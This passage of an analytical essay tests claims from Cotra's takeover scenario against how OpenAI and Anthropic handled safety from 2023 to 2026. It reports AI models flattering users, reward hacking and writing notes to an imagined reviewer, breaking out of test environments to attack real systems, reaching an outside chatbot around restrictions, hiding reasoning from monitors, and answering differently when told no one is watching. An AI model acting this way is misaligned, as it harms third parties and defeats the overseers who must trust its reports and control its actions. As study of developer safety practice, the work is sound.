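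No test in OpenAI's pre-launch review measured sycophancy, although the company had known about the problem for years. It had warned in a footnote to its March 2023 GPT-4 system card that the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer could get worse as models grew. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made this work part of the review.

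OpenAI therefore had to choose between figures that looked good and a few people's impression that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users in the test had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that, days before OpenAI withdrew the update, an employee had boasted online that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o model so quickly. OpenAI did not give haste as a reason for the mistake, and the boast doesn't show that a slower launch would have caught it. The tests did not measure sycophancy, so another month of them might have given the same good results.

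OpenAI quickly withdrew the new version. It monitored the model's use over the weekend and by Sunday had seen that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

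On 2 May OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its reviews and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It would also treat bad behaviour, including deception, as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception by the model itself, but used them mainly to track its progress.

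This last detail bears on claim 4, that developers are not especially vigilant about takeover. A model that hides its aims would deceive people, which is the sign Cotra worried about. OpenAI tested for deception, but until May 2025 the results could not usually stop a release. The episode also supports claim 3, that developers make real efforts on everyday safety, because OpenAI had several layers of review and reversed its decision within days.

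The evidence is mixed on claim 6, that developers respond to warning signs by training away the visible behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model, looked for the cause in its own reward signals and published what it found. But it also planned to adjust the training of later versions to steer them away from sycophancy, which is the kind of response Cotra expected. Nothing in the episode suggests that the model understood how OpenAI judged it, so this was not an example of the training game but a simpler case of the same weakness, in which training on human approval rewarded behaviour that the developer did not want. Ordinary users could see the fault within a weekend, but withdrawing a model quickly does not protect against the hidden faults that Cotra feared.

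### Stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first model it had released under them. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but wrote that it could no longer rule this out. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the relevant tests. Anthropic's staff had started preparing the safeguards early because they expected a model like this soon.

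The safeguards covered misuse and theft. Anthropic said they included classifiers (smaller programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons) and rewards for outsiders who found ways round them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model. This would presumably also slow a model that tried to copy itself, but Anthropic presented it as a defence against people.

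OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology under its framework. OpenAI too said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definite evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

Both companies acted before they had proof of danger, and they accepted that classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. This was better than Magma's behaviour, but it addressed a different danger. A person who wants a weapon is a threat even if the model has no aims of its own, and a filter on weapons questions gives little evidence of whether the model is honest with its developers. By 2026, OpenAI's policy for models rated High also called for protection against deceptive behaviour when the company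 used them heavily in its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly put this in place.

Neither company has reported that the safeguards delayed its releases. Anthropic had prepared early, so it never had to choose between releasing Opus 4 without protection and holding it back. That was good planning, which a policy with published thresholds makes possible. But because the safeguards were ready, we can't infer from the first activations of these rules what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done otherwise.

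### Did safety ever set the date?

Safety work delayed releases, but less and less. The developers' own accounts contain three clear delays: about six months for the first Claude, part of the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4, and a few days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the later cases, developers mostly kept to the release date and adjusted other parts of the release, such as a tested substitute for GPT-4o, weapons filters for Opus 4, or a document published some weeks after the model.

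OpenAI's employees and testers said that testing time shrank as models improved, and that competition was the reason. If caution grew with capability, testing time should at least have held steady. Still, the reported squeeze on testing is weak evidence about claim 2, that developers will not pause in time. Nobody thought that GPT-4o or o3 could defeat humanity, so a short testing period for these models was a judgement about modest dangers. Developers had also learned how to test, had written down what they were looking for and could prepare in advance.

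Competition had become harder to resist by then. When Anthropic delayed the first Claude, it had no product and there was no chatbot market to fall behind in. By April 2025 it was on course for $2 billion in annual revenue, and Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on". He hoped instead to lead other companies towards better practice by example. In his March interview he had estimated that the amount companies were willing to spend on training was rising about tenfold a year. His remarks support claim 1, that developers aim for maximum capability, and he heads the company with the best record of delay.

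No developer announced in these years that it had stopped training a more capable model over safety concerns. Both of the longer delays applied to models that already existed. OpenAI's framework would have forbidden further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, but the company reported no such result before 2026. A company could have abandoned a training run without telling anyone, but late models aren't evidence of that. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all behind schedule on their largest models, but did not give safety as the reason. Developers first publicly announced pauses in training over safety in 2026, after they found their own models doing things that alarmed them.

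## When and why did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down in 2026?

Both companies slowed down several times in 2026. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public for about four months, stopped part of its training in the summer and delayed starting its next model in the autumn. OpenAI interrupted training twice and dropped a planned release. Many of these decisions followed misbehaviour by the companies' own models, so the year is the best available test of claim 6, that developers respond to warning signs by training the visible behaviour away.

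### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

In February 2026, Anthropic was training a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with reinforcement learning when staff noticed signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also piled up disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks to keep it from learning them again. Anthropic described the episode on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

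Three days is a short delay, but the response was better than Magma's. Magma would have penalised the notes and carried on, and its model might then have stopped writing to the reviewer while still aiming to please one. Returning to an earlier version removes both the habit and its hidden causes, as long as the causes didn't begin before the visible signs. The disclaimers are a small example of the problem Cotra described, since Anthropic rewarded signs of honesty and the model produced more of those signs.

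By spring Anthropic was also producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a practice task, the software the model works in, and the rules that score it, and a faulty one can reward cheating. Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to leave out its real reasons.

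In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. Some flawed ones still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed warnings as false alarms. Training on the environments already in use may have continued, since the freeze applied to changes.

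Anthropic was also worried about cybersecurity. In early April, as Gizmodo recalled, it said it would not release Mythos publicly for that reason, and it began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work. It gave Mythos only a restricted release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, quotes a post from October in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

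This was the longest delay Anthropic had reported since the first Claude, and it came when the company had paying customers and close rivals. The estimate of the cost is again Amodei's. The stated danger was cyberattack, which a company could fear without considering takeover, so the delay counts more against the racing forward assumption than against the naive safety effort assumption. But shortly before the delay, in February, Anthropic had rolled back its written commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

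### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, later counted about 700 agents involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

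Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in, thought the agents wanted a better score on the test and found no sign of a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. This is less frightening than a plot, but a desire for reward is also one of the motives that Cotra gave Alex for seizing control.

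OpenAI had good protections but did not use them everywhere. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from tests run after the attack that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Its internal monitoring had focused on staff's use of new models and on the largest training runs, and had not covered every test or training run in which a model used tools. This fits Cotra's point about commercial incentives, since a company has more reason to protect what it sells than what it uses internally.

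OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

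The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons. On 7 August it had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the attack. According to Axios, OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

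OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and declared that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, though it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September it began releasing the model to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and presented it as better than Anthropic's best. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and its release. OpenAI's staff evidently did a great deal in that time, but OpenAI alone judged whether it was enough.

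### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The same outside company had built all the tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's first account, published on 30 July.

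On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Later that month Anthropic found a fourth incident like the earlier three. It had happened in January, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

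Anthropic paused outside companies' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand or deploy a better version of a new monitoring program.

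Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this reading and admitted that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from midway points in its test, with clearer clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly.

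One smaller result is more worrying for anyone who takes the training game seriously. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its conduct, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Adjusting answers to the audience is a small-scale version of what Cotra feared from a much more capable model. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or escape oversight in any of the incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop.

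### OpenAI's second pause

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He added that this did not mean halting training, according to quotations in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile article on a site that republishes news and commentary.

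OpenAI stopped again within two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report. OpenAI halted that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training, testing and everyday running. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

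The scope of this pause matters more than its length. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments, which can help build the model's successors. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models with tools, so it restricted this internal deployment too.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. By contrast, in 2024 OpenAI planned to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests showed. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, it promised to let a model's own bad behaviour block a launch. It appears to have kept that promise with Astra, at a time when Anthropic had just released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5.

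The gap lasted only until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results at lower cost. The technology site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI had widened its monitoring for this reason. The September pause therefore did not stop OpenAI from selling, within about two months, a model that it considered better at advancing AI research than any it had sold before.

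### Six weeks before the next Claude

Anthropic's last slowdown of the year was in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In its key paragraph, reproduced on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

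Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. By contrast, both companies had paused training in the summer after something went wrong. Roon, a popular AI commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, had welcomed those pauses but hoped the industry would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events", Nolan reported. Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a developer doing so. Unlike any of the delays of 2023 to 2025, it applied to a more capable model that did not yet exist.

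Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", though he expected readers to find it short. He said the leading US companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic would lose about half of a typical lead in six weeks. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI had interrupted its own training that autumn and Anthropic could use the spare computing power for other work, such as later stages of training for models it had already pretrained.

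Anthropic also held back general release of some newer models until its programs for detecting misuse improved. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the wait experimental and presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

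The 14-day period is short, but unlike a delay in selling a model, the rule addresses the part of Cotra's story in which copies of Alex improve the training of later copies. However, it exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Some safety work, such as building better automated tests, also helps researchers make models more capable.

### Did the companies just train the behaviour away?

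Magma responded to a warning sign by punishing the behaviour in training and continuing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of 2026 are detailed enough to compare with this, and the table lists what they reported changing after each warning sign.

| Warning sign | Training | Containment | Monitoring | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: reward hacking in Mythos Preview | Discarded three days of training and changed the tasks | — | Already reviewed environments automatically | — |
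| Anthropic, spring: faulty environments and growing security risks | Froze changes for about a month, then re-certified repaired environments | Blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default | Made unexpected behaviour on its computers easier to see | Moved about 150 product engineers, and some researchers, to security and related work |
| Anthropic, July and August: access to real systems | Paused higher-risk environments and made further efforts to repair them | Strengthened test environments and set rules for outside testers | Added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen | Agreed to an independent METR investigation with access to employees |
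| OpenAI, July: attack on Hugging Face | Paused for two weeks and strengthened rewards against unsafe behaviour | Isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and other systems | Extended monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models | Put safety, security and research teams on call for alerts |
| OpenAI, September: access to an outside chatbot | Stopped the run and paused other tool-using work | Promised additional safeguards before restarting | — | — |

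OpenAI's changes to training after the Hugging Face attack were similar to Magma's. OpenAI improved the reward signals that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, trained models to be more honest about their actions, and covered more of the situations in which a model might do harm. It then built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and included tempting targets that the model was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

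That is a large improvement. OpenAI presented the score as evidence of alignment and described Astra as its most aligned model to date. But a model that had only learned to recognise such tests would also score zero, as Cotra had warned. OpenAI also described monitoring as a second layer of protection in case the model misbehaved anyway.

Anthropic's evidence has the same ambiguity. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning it had seen, and thought this might explain part of the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The researchers were therefore cautious about the result, because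 they could not tell how the models would behave outside a simulation.

Both companies also took precautions that Magma does not. Isolating a model from the internet limits the harm it can cause, whatever its aims, without rewarding it for hiding those aims. Anthropic designed the monitor in its training environments to avoid encouraging models to evade it, which shows that its staff were aware of the danger of selecting for concealment. None of these measures was especially advanced, and some were overdue. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

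Anthropic departed further from Magma's workflow by looking for a cause. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed to the incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far. The experiment supports the suspicion that cheating in training can lead to much more dangerous behavior elsewhere, and it gives Anthropic a reason to repair the environments instead of only punishing the behavior they produce.

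Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning and admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In response, it added tests modelled on the incidents, but expected that other gaps remained.

Claim 6 is therefore roughly right about one part of the companies' response but wrong about the response as a whole. The companies stopped, investigated, restricted their models' access and invited outsiders to examine what had happened. They also retrained the models and treated fewer bad acts in tests as progress, because nobody had a better way to measure whether the underlying problem was gone.

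Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the changes "a good first step" in Nolan's article. He wanted the companies to use the extra time for the serious preventative controls he thought were still missing.

### What did not slow down

Customers would hardly have noticed the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Both companies delayed or dropped some models, but released replacements or other models within weeks or a few months.

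Faster progress also helps make up for each pause. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated, as the Associated Press reported in an article carried by WPXI, that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far as in a year at the old speed (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The real delay affects only one stage of training, so the total might be higher.

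The estimate does not cover tasks whose goals are hard to specify, which include much of scientific research and, as critics of the companies' plans point out, much of alignment. If AI speeds up well-specified work first, a pause of the same length would add less safety relative to capability each year, and a developer would need longer pauses just to keep the same balance.

Amodei's claim of six weeks is also difficult to check. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false.

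There is some better evidence that Anthropic did move the date. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Companies risk legal penalties for false statements in such documents, and even this critic believed that Anthropic had moved something. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to its competitors.

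The early disclosure also weakens Amodei's announcement because the delay was already public by 30 November. The prospectus gave protection against theft of the model's weights as the reason for the delay, and the essay added alignment. Preventing theft matters a great deal when a stolen model could be used for cyberattacks, but a company that cared only about rivals and criminals would also want to prevent it. The delay is better evidence against the naive safety effort assumption if alignment was part of the reason from the beginning, but the two documents do not settle whether it was.

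Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. It is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the essay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy. Still, the rise suggests that an announced pause of this length need not frighten shareholders, so the pause is weaker evidence of what a company would do when restraint threatened its business.

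### Objections from inside

Much of the pressure to slow down came from the people who build the models. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with Amodei's September essay and added that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

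According to Freedom Bunker, Pachocki went further in an essay on 22 November, calling for industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on how well developers understood their models' behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Such statements make it hard to call the leaders of either company indifferent. But common limits have no force until other developers accept them, and both companies were still training and selling models when their leaders made these appeals.

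By mid-August, OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety or alignment teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had defended the shorter tests in 2025. People leave companies for many reasons, so the departures are weak evidence of a dispute, but OpenAI was rebuilding its protections without some of the people who knew them best. In the same article, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She thought developers should have enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, but that pacing should not mean a fixed delay.

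On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates saw a widening gap between what the models could do and what people could control. Some thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, some wanted them to stop training new ones, and others believed the problem could be solved. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

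The employees' main technical worry was hidden reasoning. They told Axios that the most advanced internal models increasingly concealed how they reached their conclusions and sometimes wrote deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

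These sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models they described. But Anthropic's own tests are consistent with their account. Its new monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the July incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's separate program for blocking escapes did catch such behaviour reliably, but both companies had made reading models' reasoning an important part of their response to the summer's events.

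OpenAI told Axios that its safety rules were now stricter and might delay some releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model is not safe merely because its developer never releases it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models at its own expense. The first point is correct, and it limits what the Mythos delay can show about claim 2 (that developers will not pause before they have models capable of takeover). An unreleased model can be dangerous inside the company that made it, so the most important evidence on this claim is whether a company stops training and using such models, and for how long.

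In his second essay, Amodei called a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his newsletter, thezvi, that Amodei had not explained why he believed Anthropic could build it safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

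## How much do developers spend on safety?

Safety work takes time, and it also uses computing power, money and staff that could go to other projects. Anthropic has estimated its own safety share at about 6%. That is far higher than Cotra's guess of 100 workers in 100,000, but it covers only one week and one kind of spending. Comparing it with another company's figure requires knowing what each company counted as safety, what total it divided by, and who did the counting.

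### What counts, and as a share of what

The narrowest definition of safety spending covers only research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and testing. A wider definition adds filters against misuse, security for a model's weights, and programs that monitor what a model does. These kinds of spending address different dangers, so a company that doubles its spending on security may be much better protected against theft without learning anything more about its model's aims.

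A developer's safety share depends just as much on the total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses hypothetical accounts to show what a developer might disclose. In this example, research with little effect on capability takes 4% of all compute, filters against misuse take another 4%, and research of every kind takes 68%. The company could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all compute, 8% if it included the filters, or about 6% of its research compute (4 ÷ 68).

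Companies also count their total compute differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through the clouds of partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, Anthropic pays for the compute used for these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for this compute and booked only 20% of the revenue. A safety project of the same size would therefore have made up a smaller share of compute in Anthropic's accounts than in OpenAI's.

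The companies measure their own safety spending, and at least one of them doesn't normally keep the records needed to do so. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as one pool, which the company plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". To calculate the share used for safety, Anthropic had to go back and label the work.

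### Alignment work that sold products

Even perfect spending records would not settle whether some work counts as safety or capability research, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capability work has lost most of its meaning.

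Its main example is training on human feedback, the method Cotra extrapolated in her story about Magma. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers had proposed ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI then mostly did something simpler, rewarding language models for answers that people liked, which led to InstructGPT, a model that followed users' instructions. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued roughly that this was alignment work because a model able to look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT inherited ideas and techniques from both projects, and a researcher on the team around that time described it to the essay's author as "WebGPT minus the Web".

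Christiano has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argued that avoiding human feedback would have hidden what models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. The essay answers the first point by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. It answers the second by arguing that people can always imagine a worse alternative to justify speeding things up.

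The InstructGPT result is strong evidence that human feedback made models more useful. Nobody can settle whether another company would soon have done the same, but the answer doesn't affect how the spending is counted. OpenAI's researchers could sincerely call the work safety research, and it also helped create one of the most successful products in history.

The same reasoning could make almost any capability spending count as safety spending. According to the essay, Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified training larger language models partly on the grounds that alignment research needed models strong enough to discuss human values. Dean and Larsen go to the other extreme and count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Under their rule, InstructGPT would have added nothing to OpenAI's safety share.

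### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of safety spending in July 2023, when it promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI could have kept this promise while devoting a small and shrinking share of its compute to the problem, because it fixed the amount in 2023 and its compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would equal about 7% of OpenAI's compute a year later, 2% after two years and less than 1% after three. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years instead of providing it in each of them, these shares would be a quarter as large. They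 would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly denied its requests for chips. Leike had a grievance and Fortune's sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree.

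That summer Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new commitment is larger because it is no longer tied to the compute of 2023, but it is also vaguer because it could cover filters, testing and product work that the Superalignment team had nothing to do with. A promise to one named team is easier to check, since its members know how much compute they received and can complain, as Leike did.

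### The figures for 2026

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company published the estimate on 17 September in an analysis of how to measure the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12% of the same compute. The two shares may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research.

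Gan notes that the estimate relied on "best-effort labels". A single week may also be unusual, particularly if a large training run was under way. The week ended before Anthropic told three organisations that its models had entered their systems, so the estimate can't reflect what the company changed afterwards.

The dollar value of the 6% depends on how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which Gan cites, was about 60%. If that share still held, safety took 6% of 60%, or 3.6%, of all Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, so safety's share would be about $360 million for the quarter.

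The 60% figure for research may be too low. Gan calculates from the prospectus that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took 73%, the safety share would be 4.4% of the total, or about $440 million. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, not all of which is research. Both estimates of the safety share also assume that the July week was typical of the quarter and that an hour of safety compute costs the same as any other.

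Three or four hundred million dollars a quarter is a lot of money for a field that was tiny when Cotra wrote, but some researchers have proposed that developers spend a much larger share on safety. Gan notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety and ethical use. The comparison with Anthropic's 6% is rough, because a budget includes salaries as well as compute, but that share would have to be several times larger to come close.

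Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much research gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project that nine Claude agents ran from start to finish in 800 combined hours. The agents used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of a performance gap on their task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. At that price, $360 million would pay for 20,000 such projects. The example shows that useful safety work can be cheap, but alignment research as a whole may not be, because researchers often can't score alignment problems as precisely as Anthropic could score this task.

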